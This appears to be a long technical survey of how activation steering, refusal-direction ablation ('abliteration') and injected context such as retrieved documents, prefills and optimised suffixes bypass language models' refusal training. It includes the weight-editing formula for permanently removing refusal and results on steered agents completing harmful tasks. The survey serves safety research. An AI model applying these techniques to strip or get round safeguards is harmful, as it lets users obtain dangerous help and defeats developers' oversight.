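# Activation steering and token contamination: how injected context and internal interventions bypass a language model's safety training

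## How chat models learn to refuse, and what token contamination means

Developers train chat models such as ChatGPT and Claude to refuse requests for help with weapons, fraud, malware and similar harms. Activation steering and token contamination are two ways to bypass that training while the model is in use. In activation steering, someone with access to the model's internals changes the numbers it computes as it runs. In token contamination, text elsewhere in the conversation changes how the model responds to a request it would otherwise refuse. Either can produce a jailbreak, which is any input or intervention that makes a model comply with a request it was trained to refuse.

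### From tokens to an answer

A language model works on tokens, units of text that are often a word or part of one. Given a sequence of tokens, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Software picks one, usually at random in proportion to those probabilities, appends it and runs the model again. The model's context is everything it conditions on at a given step: the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), the user's messages, any documents, and its own answer so far.

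Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, write the computation in two lines. Each token position *i* starts as a vector that depends only on the token there. Layer *l* then adds to it twice:

x̃ᵢ⁽ˡ⁾ = xᵢ⁽ˡ⁾ + Attn⁽ˡ⁾(x₁⁽ˡ⁾, …, xᵢ⁽ˡ⁾)

xᵢ⁽ˡ⁺¹⁾ = x̃ᵢ⁽ˡ⁾ + MLP⁽ˡ⁾(x̃ᵢ⁽ˡ⁾)

Attention (Attn) brings in information from other positions. The MLP, a small neural network, works on one position at a time. The running vector is called the residual stream, and its value at a given layer is called an activation. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into next-token probabilities.

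Steering relies on every layer adding to the same stream. Anyone with access to the stream can add their own vector, and the later layers will process the sum like any other activation. Contamination relies on the attention term, which at position *i* covers positions 1 to *i*. Earlier text can therefore alter the vector at every later position, but later text cannot alter the vectors before it.

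A conversation reaches the model as one long token sequence. A chat template uses special tokens to mark where the system prompt, the user's turn and the model's turn begin and end. The model learns in training what usually follows these markers, but the architecture treats them like any other tokens and does not enforce the roles they mark.

### Refusal as a likely continuation

During pretraining, a chat model learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of text. It can then continue almost any text, including instructions for a crime. Refusal training comes next, and *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI does it in two stages.

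The first stage is supervised fine-tuning, or training on model answers to copy. OpenAI takes a safety-related request, attaches the relevant policy text, and has a reasoning model work out an answer with the policy in view. A judge model filters out unsafe answers. The training example then pairs the reasoning and the answer with the original request, minus the policy text, so that the model learns to apply the policy without seeing it. The second stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers, a reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more probable. For the reasoning model o3, the reward depended on whether the model had correctly refused. For GPT-5, OpenAI changed the reward to

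r = h · s

where *h* is helpfulness and *s* is safety, each between 0 and 1. A severe violation earns nothing however helpful it is, while a refusal that offers useful alternatives can still earn something. The reason for the change was brittleness. OpenAI had trained o3 to judge the apparent intent of a request, and o3 fully answered a technically phrased question while refusing a blunter request for the same information.

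Both stages adjust the model's weights to make certain continuations more probable after certain contexts. The model generates a refusal such as "I'm sorry, I can't help with that" through the same next-token process it uses to write a recipe or a poem. No separate component inspects the request and blocks the answer.

If that is right, the model refuses with some probability, and repeating a request enough times should sometimes get an answer. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) gave 50 harmful requests, unchanged, to Llama 2-7B-Chat, a small open model. When they asked each request once, none of their three scoring methods counted any answer as a success. When they asked each one 100 times, at the default randomness setting of a popular program for running such models, the model gave at least one harmful answer to 50% of the requests according to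 a grading model, and to roughly 42% according to an informal human reading. Nguyen and colleagues call "probabilistic suppression" a hypothesis, since some of these successes may be incoherent text that the grader wrongly accepted, though the human count makes it unlikely that all of them were. They tested only one small model from 2023, so the exact rate may not hold for current models.

### Classifiers that run beside the model

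Many commercial products do have a separate filter, and users can easily mistake its blocks for the model's own refusals. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a design in which one classifier screens the model's input and another screens its output as it streams. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes the company's classifiers as separate AI systems that stop the main model from responding. When they flag a request, such as one about cybersecurity, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model with different safeguards, so the same weights can seem cautious or permissive depending on the systems running alongside them.

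A safeguard is not always fully separate from the model it protects. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) tests linear probes, simple classifiers that take a weighted sum of that model's activations. Such a probe shares the model's representation of a request, so it may fail to recognize some of the same harmful ones, but it does not write the answer. A jailbreak that works on the model alone may therefore fail against the product built on it, and a blocked attack does not show that the model itself would have refused.

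### What the term covers

"Token contamination" is not an established technical term. The nearest published term is "context contamination", which Shayegani, Dong and Abu-Ghazaleh used in *Jailbreak in Pieces* (2023). They attacked models that take both images and text. They altered an innocent-looking picture until the image encoder, which turns pictures into vectors, gave it a vector close to that of a harmful picture, and then paired it with a vague, harmless question. With the most effective kind of picture, human annotators judged 87% of attempts on LLaVA successful, and 63% on another model. Once a model had produced one harmful answer, it went on answering harmful follow-ups typed as plain text, and they called this effect contamination. Their evidence for it is a set of sample conversations, which show that it can happen but not how often.

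This report defines token contamination a little more widely, as text in the context that changes how the model represents or continues later tokens, so that it no longer refuses as trained. The natural test is to remove that text, keep the request the same and check whether the model refuses again. By this definition, the harmful answer in Shayegani and colleagues' conversations is a contaminant. The doctored picture is not, because it isn't text, though it enters the same sequence of vectors and may well work in a similar way. A request disguised by its own wording is a borderline case, because there is no separate text to remove.

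Several neighbouring terms mean something else:

- Benchmark contamination is the presence of test questions in a model's training data. It inflates test scores and has nothing to do with refusal.
- Training-data poisoning plants examples in the training data. It changes the weights, and so can affect every later user, whereas token contamination leaves the weights alone and lasts only as long as the text stays in the context. (Planting documents in a database that a model searches also goes by the name of poisoning, but it works through the context.)
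- Prompt injection places an instruction in material that the model processes, and the model obeys it as though the user or developer had given it. Shayegani and colleagues hid such instructions in images, so that a user who asked for a cover letter got one with the attacker's content worked in. No refusal had to fail for that. An injected instruction that does defeat a refusal is both things at once.

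### A document that gives no instructions

The definition is hard to apply to a document that contains no command or harmful content but still makes a refusal less likely. Many such documents come from retrieval-augmented generation, in which a search program finds passages related to the user's question and adds them to the model's context.

An, Zhang and Dredze (2025), in *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, put 5,592 harmful questions to eleven models, with and without five paragraphs retrieved from Wikipedia. Llama-3-8B gave unsafe answers to 0.3% of the questions on their own and to 9.2% with the paragraphs. The rate was still 7.9% when the paragraphs were safe, and because 94.7% of the retrieved sets were safe, about four fifths of the model's unsafe answers with retrieval came with safe paragraphs. The model sometimes repurposed harmless information and sometimes, despite an instruction to use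 only the documents, added harmful material from its training. The effect varied between models. With safe paragraphs, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rate rose from 0.3% to 0.7%, while Gemma-7B became slightly safer, apparently because it was poor at using documents.

The experiment does not isolate the effect of contamination, because the prompt with documents also told the model to answer from them. It also cannot separate the effect of the documents' topic from the effect of the length they add.

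*RAG-Safety-Bench* (Indira Saravanan and Fraser, 2026) separated some of these effects by testing five open models on 346 harmful questions under four conditions: no documents, documents that contained the answer, documents on the topic without the answer, and random harmless documents. Documents with the answer raised harmful output in every model. Random documents produced the safest behaviour, partly because models declined for lack of information, so length alone does not weaken refusal. The most relevant condition here is on-topic documents without the answer, which clearly raised harmful output in only one model, Qwen-2.5-7B. In one example, Qwen refused the question when it was asked without documents, but when given on-topic documents, it wrote that they did not contain the answer and then listed steps anyway.

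A document with no instruction in it can meet the definition of contamination, but it clearly did so in only one model out of five, and the same kind of document left most of the others at or below their baseline. Contamination therefore depends on the text, the request and the model together. These results don't show whether the document changes how the model represents the request or only how it continues. An and colleagues suspect that a relevant context makes the topic look unproblematic, and that safety training did not cover summarising sources, but they leave the mechanism to future work.

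### Three kinds of access

An attacker's options depend on their access to the model. With text-only access, also called black-box access, a person sends text and gets text back. Chat websites offer this access, which is enough for token contamination.

Some programming interfaces also let the caller write the first words of the model's answer, called a prefill, which the model continues as if it had written them. Anthropic's *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control*, an older documentation page, recommended prefills for ordinary purposes such as making the model start directly in a data format or stay in character. A caller can also use a prefill to open the answer with words of agreement, which gives providers a reason to withdraw the feature. The entry for 7 October 2026 in Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) warns that a prefill can return an error on Claude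 Haiku 5.5. Anthropic has also restricted the editing of earlier turns on Claude Fable 5.2, where a caller who rewrites an earlier message and then sends back the model's reasoning from a later turn gets an error. According to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, this restriction is meant to stop competitors from copying its models by training on their outputs, so any protection against contamination would be a side effect.

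White-box access is the ability to read and change a model's internals. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model has it, and can steer activations, edit weights, write any prefill, delete the system prompt and leave out the classifiers. Outsiders normally can't do any of this to a model that runs only on its developer's servers, so only the developer can steer it. Some attacks need white-box access to only part of a system. Shayegani and colleagues needed the internals of the image encoder, which was public, but not those of the language model.

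### What an attack success rate measures

Most evidence on jailbreaks comes as an attack success rate, which is the share of harmful requests that a model answers harmfully under a given attack, according to some judge. The judge may be a list of refusal phrases to search for, a trained classifier, or a language model with a scoring guide. The choice of judge can affect the rate more than the choice of attack does. Nguyen and colleagues scored eight attacks on three small models with all three kinds of judge. The table gives the results for three of the attacks and the average over all eight.

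| Attack | No refusal phrase found | Trained classifier | Model with scoring guide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into rarely used languages | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| Nested fictional scenes | 66.0% | 0.0% | 37.3% |
| Persuasive rewording | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |
| Average of all eight attacks | 68.3% | 20.0% | 26.8% |

Translation ranked first when answers were scored by phrase matching and last when they were scored with the scoring guide. Of one model's 50 answers, 31 only translated the request back into English. Phrase matching doesn't count such an answer as a refusal because it contains no apology, even though it doesn't help with the request. Arditi and colleagues guard against this by reporting separate scores for refusal phrases and harmful content.

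Even the better judges make mistakes. Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, tested six common judges on the same human-labelled answers. The best, JADES, agreed with the human labels 92.3% of the time on one dataset and wrongly flagged 5.8% of the failed attempts as jailbreaks. That dataset was introduced in the same work as JADES, but JADES also ranked first on the other dataset. Among answers with no outright refusal, about a third of those the JailbreakBench judge flagged as jailbreaks were not jailbreaks according to the human labels. Judges can also miss harmful answers on particular subjects. Indira Saravanan and Fraser found that one safety classifier flagged 0.2% of answers about fraud and scams, while another flagged 16.2% of the same answers.

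Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, give the arithmetic. If α is the true success rate, TPR the share of real successes that the judge catches and FPR the share of failures that it wrongly counts, the expected score is

E[ASR] = TPR · α + FPR · (1 − α)

In their example, two models each comply half the time, and the judge is 80% accurate on both. It reports 60% for one and 46% for the other because its mix of false positives and false negatives differs between them. When true rates are low, false positives can outnumber true ones. With a true rate of 1%, a judge that catches every success and has a false-positive rate of 5.8% reports nearly 7%. Judge error could therefore account for some of Llama-3-8B's rise from 0.3% to 7.9% in the retrieval results above, since bare refusals are easy to score and long answers on sensitive topics are not.

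An attack's success rate also depends on the number of attempts. If each try succeeds with probability *p*, at least one of *K* independent tries succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴷ. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a published comparison in which one attack had 392 tries per request and the other had one. At *p* = 0.01, 392 tries give a 98% chance of at least one success. They also resampled unmodified requests 50 times each on Llama 2 7B, at a high randomness setting, and reached a success rate of 83%. The best purpose-built attack in an earlier study of that model reached 88%, under a somewhat different judge.

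That earlier study used 160 supposedly harmful prompts, and models answered between 31% and 52% of them without any attack. Some were as mild as a request for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that, of the ten prompts in the study's political category, answering one would clearly break OpenAI's policy, answering seven would be borderline, and answering two would be plainly acceptable.

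An attack's success rate can also depend on the system prompt. When Arditi and colleagues removed a single direction from Llama-2 7B's internal computation to disable refusal, the attack succeeded 22.6% of the time with the model's default system prompt and 79.9% without it.

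## Steering vectors and the refusal direction

The direction that Arditi and colleagues removed from Llama-2 is a vector, a list of numbers with the same length as one of the model's activations. While the model runs, a person with white-box access can add such a vector to the activations or remove the part of the activations that lies along it.

### Adding a vector and removing a component

Call an activation h. Steering by addition replaces it with

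h′ = h + αv

where v is the steering vector and the number α sets the strength. A negative α pushes the activation the opposite way.

Researchers usually find v by difference-in-means. They run the model on a set of harmful requests and a set of harmless ones, record the activation at the same layer and position each time, and subtract one average from the other:

v = (mean of h over harmful requests) − (mean of h over harmless requests)

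Features common to both sets cancel out, so v contains only the differences between them, including accidental ones. If the harmful requests happened to be longer, v would partly reflect length. Adding v to the activations of a harmless request moves them towards the harmful average.

Ablation takes a vector r of length 1 and computes

h′ = h − (h·r)r

The dot product h·r measures how far h extends along r. Suppose h = (2, 1) and r = (0.6, 0.8). Then h·r = 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2, and h′ = (2, 1) − 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.8, −0.6). h′ has no component along r, because h′·r = 0.8 × 0.6 − 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.

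Subtracting a fixed 2r from this activation would give the same result as ablation. But h = (1, 0) has a component of only 0.6 along r, so subtracting 2r would leave a component of −1.4, while ablation would again leave zero. Arditi and colleagues measured how well altered models still predicted text and found that ablation harmed this ability less than methods based on addition.

### One direction in thirteen models

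"Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction" (Arditi et al., 2024) introduced the claim that a single direction governs refusal. The study covered 13 open chat models from five families (Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama-2 and Llama-3), with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For each model, the researchers computed the difference between the mean activations on 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests. They did this at every layer and at each template token between the request and the answer, producing many candidate vectors. They then tested the candidates on further requests and picked one per model that stopped refusals when ablated, caused them when added, and otherwise changed little.

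The unmodified models refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a public test set. With the refusal direction ablated at every layer and position, they refused less often and produced unsafe answers. Llama-3 8B, for instance, wrote a defamatory article about a US president, which it had previously declined to do. The models normally followed a set of 100 ordinary instructions, but they began to refuse these when the direction was added. Gemma 7B declined to list the health benefits of yoga, saying that yoga could be dangerous.

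A second test used 159 requests from another benchmark, HarmBench, and compared removing the refusal direction with other jailbreaks. The table gives attack success rates in percent. The last column covers an attack that searches for a new string of tokens for each request.

| Model | Plain request | Direction removed, default system prompt | Direction removed, no system prompt | String optimised for each request |
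|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 0.0 | 22.6 | 79.9 | 34.5 |
| Llama-2 13B | 0.5 | 6.9 | 61.0 | 28.0 |
| Llama-2 70B | 0.0 | 4.4 | 62.9 | 36.0 |
| Qwen 7B | 7.0 | 79.2 | 74.8 | 79.5 |
| Qwen 14B | 9.5 | 84.3 | 74.8 | 83.5 |
| Qwen 72B | 8.5 | 78.0 | 79.2 | not reported |

On Qwen, removing one vector worked about as well as running a separate search for every request, but the Llama-2 results are a reason not to generalize from this. With its default system prompt, Llama-2 70B gave harmful answers to fewer than one in twenty requests even after the removal, which suggests that text in the context can sustain refusal through some mechanism the ablation doesn't block. The Llama-2 prompt contains explicit safety guidelines, but further tests indicated that its wording alone did not explain the difference between the Qwen and Llama-2 models.

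Removing the refusal direction had little effect on other abilities. In the largest model of each family, scores on tests of general knowledge, science questions and school mathematics changed by between −1.4 and +1.5 points. Scores fell more consistently on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, where all five models lost between 1.0 and 3.5 points. This drop is not surprising, because many of the test's questions concern conspiracies, stereotypes and misinformation, which are close to the subjects that models refuse.

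Arditi and colleagues presented their work as only an existence proof. They used the name "refusal direction" to describe what the vector does, and noted that it might equally represent "harm" or "danger".

### Suffixes that lower the same signal

The attack in the table's last column uses only text. A program searches for a suffix to append to a harmful request, keeping the changes that make a compliant answer more probable. The resulting suffixes usually look like gibberish.

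Arditi and colleagues tested an optimised suffix that bypassed refusal in Qwen 1.8B. They ran each of 128 harmful requests unchanged, with the suffix, and with a random string of the same length. They then measured how closely the activation at the last token before the answer aligned with the refusal direction. Alignment was high for the unchanged requests and stayed high with the random strings, but fell to about the level of harmless requests with the optimised suffix.

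They traced the drop to the attention heads, the parallel units of each attention step. The eight heads that contributed most to the refusal direction normally took information from the tokens of the harmful request. When the suffix was present, they took information from it instead and wrote much less of the refusal signal into the residual stream. This is the clearest case of text and steering acting on the same internal quantity, but it rests on one suffix and one small model. It also doesn't settle whether ordinary prompts can reproduce the effects of steering.

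*Between the Bars* compared optimised strings with texts of very similar meaning and found that the strings were far outside the model's usual range of input. Even so, they affected the model's activations consistently enough that unsupervised methods could separate jailbreak prompts from comparison prompts. The researchers used this pattern to derive ways to steer a model towards harmful answers without a suffix, and to make it more or less susceptible to jailbreaks.

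### One direction or many

Harmful requests vary widely, and models also refuse requests for reasons unrelated to harm. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) computed a separate direction for each of eleven kinds of refusal in three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. Some concerned safety, such as refusals of hate speech or help with crime. Others were refusals of requests that were incomplete, needed an ability the model lacked, or treated the model as a person.

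In Gemma-2-9B, the eleven vectors were further apart than they should be if one direction carried all refusal. The angle between two of them was typically about 53 to 66 degrees (a cosine similarity of 0.4 to 0.6), and several pairs were close to perpendicular.

However, adding any of the eleven directions had much the same effect. When Joad and colleagues steered Gemma at high strength, it refused between 92% and 100% of the requests it should refuse and between 93% and 100% of the harmless ones. With weaker steering, refusals of both kinds still rose together. The choice of direction mainly changed the wording. A direction derived from requests that treat the model as human produced reminders that it is not a person, and one derived from incomplete requests produced short expressions of confusion.

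Results for removing directions were less uniform. The test used a pooled set of harmful requests that the models had refused. Ablating the direction from the general safety category turned only 12.5% of these refusals into answers on Qwen, 14.1% on Llama 3 and 1.8% on Gemma 2. Ablating a direction computed from a mixture of all eleven categories raised those figures to 87.1%, 69.5% and 81.1%, respectively. The low figures are hard to reconcile with the earlier results on 13 models, and with the paper's own statement that removing the safety direction made safety-style refusals collapse. But the mixed direction is still a single vector, so one vector can remove most refusals across categories if it is computed from sufficiently varied examples.

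To explain why such different vectors steer alike, Joad and colleagues used sparse autoencoders, networks trained to express an activation as a sum of a few features from a large learned list. They found a small core of features active in all kinds of refusal, and a long tail of others tied to particular subjects or styles. On this account, each of the eleven directions combines the same core features with a different mix of the others.

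Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, made a stronger case against the single direction. They did not average activations. They trained vectors by gradient descent to meet two requirements: adding more of the vector should make refusal steadily more likely, and ablating it should unlock harmful requests while leaving harmless ones unaffected. They then looked for whole regions of such vectors. Given perpendicular unit vectors b₁, …, b_N, the region is the cone

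{λ₁b₁ + … + λ_N b_N, with every λᵢ ≥ 0 and not all of them zero}

With two vectors, the cone is the quarter-plane between them. Wollschläger and colleagues sampled 256 directions from each cone and ablated them one at a time. They found working cones of up to five dimensions in every model they tested, from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families. The more dimensions a cone had, the worse its weakest directions performed, and this decline began at lower dimensions in smaller models.

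The directions in a cone could still belong to one mechanism, because perpendicular vectors can interact when later layers mix them. Ablating one of two perpendicular refusal directions did weaken the other in later layers. The researchers therefore set a stricter test, called representational independence. Two directions pass if ablating either one leaves the activations' alignment with the other unchanged at every layer. Several directions passed and still worked as jailbreaks, though each new one worked less well than the last. In Gemma 2 2B, the jailbreak success rate rose with each additional direction ablated, and ablating four or more together worked better than ablating the difference-in-means direction. Combining difference-in-means directions from different layers brought no such gain.

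Text in the prompt can also suppress these other directions. Wollschläger and colleagues searched for suffixes that would suppress one of the independent directions, and the suffixes they found jailbroke the model 36% of the time, about as often as ablating that direction did.

Both sets of results are consistent with refusal depending on several directions together. Removing one direction may then be enough to stop the model refusing many requests, and removing more would stop it refusing the rest. The cone experiments do not prove this, because the researchers trained all their directions towards the same target answers, which they had generated by ablating the difference-in-means direction. They were therefore looking for other ways to produce answers they already had.

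*Does Representation Matching Make Refusal Harder to Ablate?* (2026) is mainly about hardening weights against the removal of refusal, but it includes a chat model without this hardening as a baseline. The baseline model's rate of refusing harmful requests first fell below 30% after the third successive removal.

Directions for other kinds of non-answer can also affect refusal. In *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026), adding either a safety direction or a missing-knowledge direction generally raised refusal, strongly in Llama but only slightly in Gemma, and the reasons the models gave for refusing differed between the two directions. *Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that steering five models against an abstention direction raised the rate of harmful responses from 0–3% to 36–94%. Random vectors,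 which can weaken refusal slightly, left the rate at 6% or below. The paper does not estimate how much of the effect came from overlap between the abstention and refusal directions. In *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (2026), five-dimensional subspaces did not capture all non-safety refusal behaviour in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B, so these refusals may require more than five dimensions.

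*Beyond a Single Direction* (2026) concluded that in reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer, the residual stream and the written reasoning carry refusal jointly. It tested steering on 100 harmful instructions that such models had refused. Steering worked better when the model could write new reasoning while being steered than when the original reasoning stayed in place. Compliant reasoning written by a steered model could also weaken refusal when it was given to the model with the steering switched off. This transplanted reasoning is an instance of token contamination that began as steering.

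### Recognising harm and refusing are different signals

Difference-in-means on harmful and harmless requests leaves it unclear whether the vector represents harmfulness or refusal, because a well-trained model refuses the harmful requests and accepts the harmless ones. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) separated the two by examining harmful requests that the model accepted and harmless ones that it refused.

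Researchers read the model's activations at two positions. At the last token of the user's request, the activations for harmful requests that the model accepted tended to group with those for other harmful requests, so the grouping followed content. At the last token of the whole prompt, after the template's closing markers, they grouped with those for other accepted requests, so the grouping followed whether the model was about to comply or refuse. Harmless requests that the model refused grouped with other harmless requests at the first position and with other refused requests at the second.

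Grouping alone doesn't show that the model uses either signal, so Zhao and colleagues extracted a direction at each position and steered with it. Both directions made models refuse harmless requests. To distinguish their effects, the researchers appended a question asking whether the request could cause harm. An answer that began with agreement meant "harmful" and one that began with "no" meant "harmless", so a vector that merely pushed the model towards the vocabulary of refusal would not produce a verdict of "harmful". Steering along the harmfulness direction changed the model's verdict on a harmless request to "harmful", while steering along the refusal direction generally left it at "harmless".

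The same measurements on jailbreak prompts showed a suppressed refusal signal throughout, but the harmfulness signal stayed strong for some kinds of jailbreak. This may resolve an older disagreement. Zou and colleagues reported in 2023 that optimised suffixes barely change a model's representation of harmfulness, and Arditi and colleagues presented their own suffix result as contrary to that. But Arditi and colleagues extracted their direction from the template tokens after the request, where Zhao and colleagues found the refusal signal. Both findings can be right if the suffix lowers the refusal signal but not the harmfulness signal.

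Fine-tuning experiments independently support this. Zhao and colleagues found that training a model to accept harmful instructions hardly altered its harmfulness signal. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports the same for training on harmless data. After further training on general instructions or coding tasks, nine versions of Llama-3.1-8B complied with 34% to 59% of harmful requests. Given one harmful and one harmless request, a linear probe frozen before this training still ranked the harmful one higher more than 99.9% of the time at the last token of the request. The gap between the two kinds of request was as wide as before at that position, but only 27% to 34% of it remained at the template's last token. Versions trained on mathematics problems kept nearly the whole gap at both positions and complied with 0.3%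 of the harmful requests.

### The linear representation hypothesis

The linear representation hypothesis underlies all this work. It holds that a trained network represents high-level concepts as directions in activation space. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, takes two more specific claims from the interpretability researcher Chris Olah. The first, "composition as addition", is that a network represents two features together as the sum of their vectors. The second, "intensity as scaling", is that a longer vector means more of the same feature. The strong form of the hypothesis holds that all features work this way, and the weak form holds that some do.

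Hewitt built a counterexample to each claim in ordinary language models. The first is a single vector that steers the model towards a different task, such as writing with negative sentiment, at each of four strengths, with each strength affecting only its own task. Increasing the vector's strength therefore changes what the model does, whereas the hypothesis predicts more of the same behaviour. The second is a pair of vectors that each steer the model well towards a different task, but whose sum steers it towards a third, unrelated task.

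Hewitt made these vectors for the purpose by gradient descent, whereas a difference in means comes from the model's own activations. He doesn't accept this as an objection, arguing that an average over activations in a high-dimensional space is also an odd object and that trained vectors often steer better. He grants that some directions may really be linear, and he invites defenders of the hypothesis to define "natural" in a way that excludes his examples.

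His result means we can't conclude that a vector is the model's concept of refusal just because it controls refusal. It does not show that the refusal direction changes meaning with strength, and over the ranges researchers have tried, adding more of a refusal vector has increased refusal. But his result does mean that the vector could do something else entirely at a strength nobody has tested.

In many open models, one well-chosen vector is enough to switch off most refusals with little loss of other abilities. But the evidence does not support the claim that a single direction explains refusal. Other vectors work too, some of them independently. The direction is also distinct from the model's recognition of harm, and a system prompt, further directions or written reasoning can keep the model refusing despite the intervention.

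### Open models with refusal removed

Ablation during a run needs software that intervenes at every layer. Arditi and colleagues showed that the same change can go into the weights permanently. If a matrix W writes its output Wx into the residual stream, replace it with

W′ = W − r(rᵀW)

Then W′x = Wx − (r·Wx)r, which is the ablation formula applied to that output. Once every matrix that writes to the stream has this edit, nothing in the model can write along r, and the model behaves exactly as it does under ablation at run time. The edited model is an ordinary file that anyone can copy and run. Making one from a 70-billion-parameter model cost less than $5 in computing in 2024 and required no further training or examples of harmful answers.

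People who make such models call the process abliteration, a blend of "ablation" and "obliteration". In *One Pass to Break Them All* (2026), Iftach Orr of the company Alice applied it to five open, safety-trained models and gave each 110 adversarial prompts. Compliance rose from 5.8% to 98.0% (539 of 550 answers). *Guardrails Under Test*, from the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, the US military academy, cautions that abliterating the largest models has uncertain results and often harms performance.

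Nobody seems to have a reliable count of abliterated models, but they are easy to get. Skye and Eam (2026), in *Blue-teaming AI Through Safety Hillclimbing*, took an abliterated Gemma 4 12B from a public model-sharing site and had an AI agent try to train safe behaviour back into it. Security researchers also study these models. *Abliterated, but Better?* (2026), which compares cybersecurity agents, cites three other papers from the same year on removing refusal from models for code or security work.

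Models edited to remove refusal are also sold commercially. In September 2026, the Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒 (SUN MEDIA) reported in *AI安全擔憂之際 Abliteration反其道推「不說不」模型* that a startup named Abliteration sells a version of GLM-5.3, an open-weight Chinese model released the month before. The company says it removed refusal by orthogonalization, the weight edit described above, and kept the model's reasoning, coding and agent abilities. It markets the model for offensive cybersecurity and for testing other systems. The model still does not produce text involving child sexual abuse or self-harm.

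### Agents that no longer refuse

Most of these experiments scored single answers to single questions. An agent, which works through a task in many steps using tools such as a browser or a code runner, could behave differently because it must stay both willing and competent throughout. *Applying Refusal-Vector Ablation to Llama 3.1 70B Agents* (2024) was an early test of this. Its small benchmark indicated that Llama 3.1's safety training carried over poorly to agent tasks even before ablation.

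In December 2026, Siu, Pavlovich and colleagues ran a broader test on four families of open-weight models with different architectures, reported in *Refusal Steering Creates Capable and Dangerous Agents*. The unaltered models refused between 29% and 85% of the tasks in AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful tasks for agents with tools. After refusal steering, they refused between 0% and 3%. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B completed 73% of the harmful tasks once steered. The models' general knowledge, accuracy in calling tools and knowledge of hazardous procedures changed little.

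The model that refused 29% of harmful agent tasks before steering was already attempting most of them, so steering had much less refusal to remove than in the model that began at 85%. The preserved abilities fit a comparison Arditi made in a forum comment, where he likened refusal to an implicit classifier in front of a model whose capability remains intact.

Siu and colleagues also tested indirect prompt injection. In three of the four model families, the steered models resisted planted instructions as well as they had before steering. In those models, declining a user's harmful request and ignoring a planted instruction seem to depend on different mechanisms. This helps someone who wants to misuse an agent, because the steered agent carries out its user's harmful tasks and is no easier for anyone else to hijack.

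## Refusal weakened by steering meant for other purposes

Abliteration and refusal steering are meant to weaken refusal. Developers also steer models for harmless reasons, such as making them answer in Spanish, write valid JSON or take a friendlier tone. Steering suits these jobs because it needs no retraining and is easy to switch off. But several experiments from 2026 found that vectors built for such purposes, and even vectors with no purpose, can make a model answer harmful requests it would otherwise refuse.

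### Random vectors

In *The Rogue Scalpel*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) first tested random vectors, which represent no particular concept. They added each of 1,000 such vectors in turn at a middle layer of three open chat models, Llama 3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Falcon3-7B, while the models responded to the 100 harmful requests in JailbreakBench. The models complied with none of the requests without steering, but random vectors raised the compliance rate to between 1% and 13%, depending on the model and the request. The average over all vectors and requests was 4.6% for Llama and 3.8% for Qwen. Llama complied most often with requests involving fraud and deception (13%) and almost never with those involving sexual content or economic harm (0.1% each).

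At the strength used in this test, the vectors lowered Llama's accuracy on a general-knowledge benchmark by less than 1%, and the judge counted incoherent answers as safe. The increase in harmful answers therefore did not come simply from damage to the model's general abilities. People who checked 100 of the answers flagged as harmful agreed with the judge on 94, so scoring errors explain little of the increase.

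The 0% baseline is less reliable because the models always picked the most probable next token, so an unsteered model gave one fixed answer per request, while the steered model gave a thousand. Nguyen and colleagues' repeated sampling of Llama 2 suggests that some of these newer models might also have complied without steering if sampled often enough. Random steering can clearly break refusal, but it is uncertain how much more often it does so than resampling without steering.

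In a test with a single harmful request, random vectors weakened refusal most when added to Llama's middle layers and much less when added to its late ones. Korznikov and colleagues infer that steering interferes while the model is still computing whether to refuse. That is plausible, but a vector added late also has fewer layers left to affect, which may explain the result.

### Sparse autoencoder features

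Nobody would deploy a random vector. Developers who want a vector with a known meaning often take one from a sparse autoencoder, the type of network that Joad and colleagues used to find features common to different kinds of refusal. Given an activation h, the autoencoder computes

z = TopK(Wₑᵀh)

ĥ = W_d z

The first line scores every feature in a long learned list and sets all but the k highest scores to zero. The second rebuilds the activation as a weighted sum of the columns of W_d, one per feature. Training brings the rebuilt ĥ as close as possible to h. Because only a few features can be active at once, each tends to respond to one recognisable thing, such as Python code. To steer with a feature, a developer adds its column to the model's activations.

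Korznikov and colleagues tried 1,000 features from an autoencoder that the company Goodfire had trained on Llama 3.1-8B. The average rate of harmful answers was 4.6%, the same as for random vectors. The two rates aren't directly comparable, because they added the features at a later layer, where random vectors are weaker. In a test on one request, with the same layer and strength for both, features produced harmful answers about 1 to 4 percentage points more often than random vectors did.

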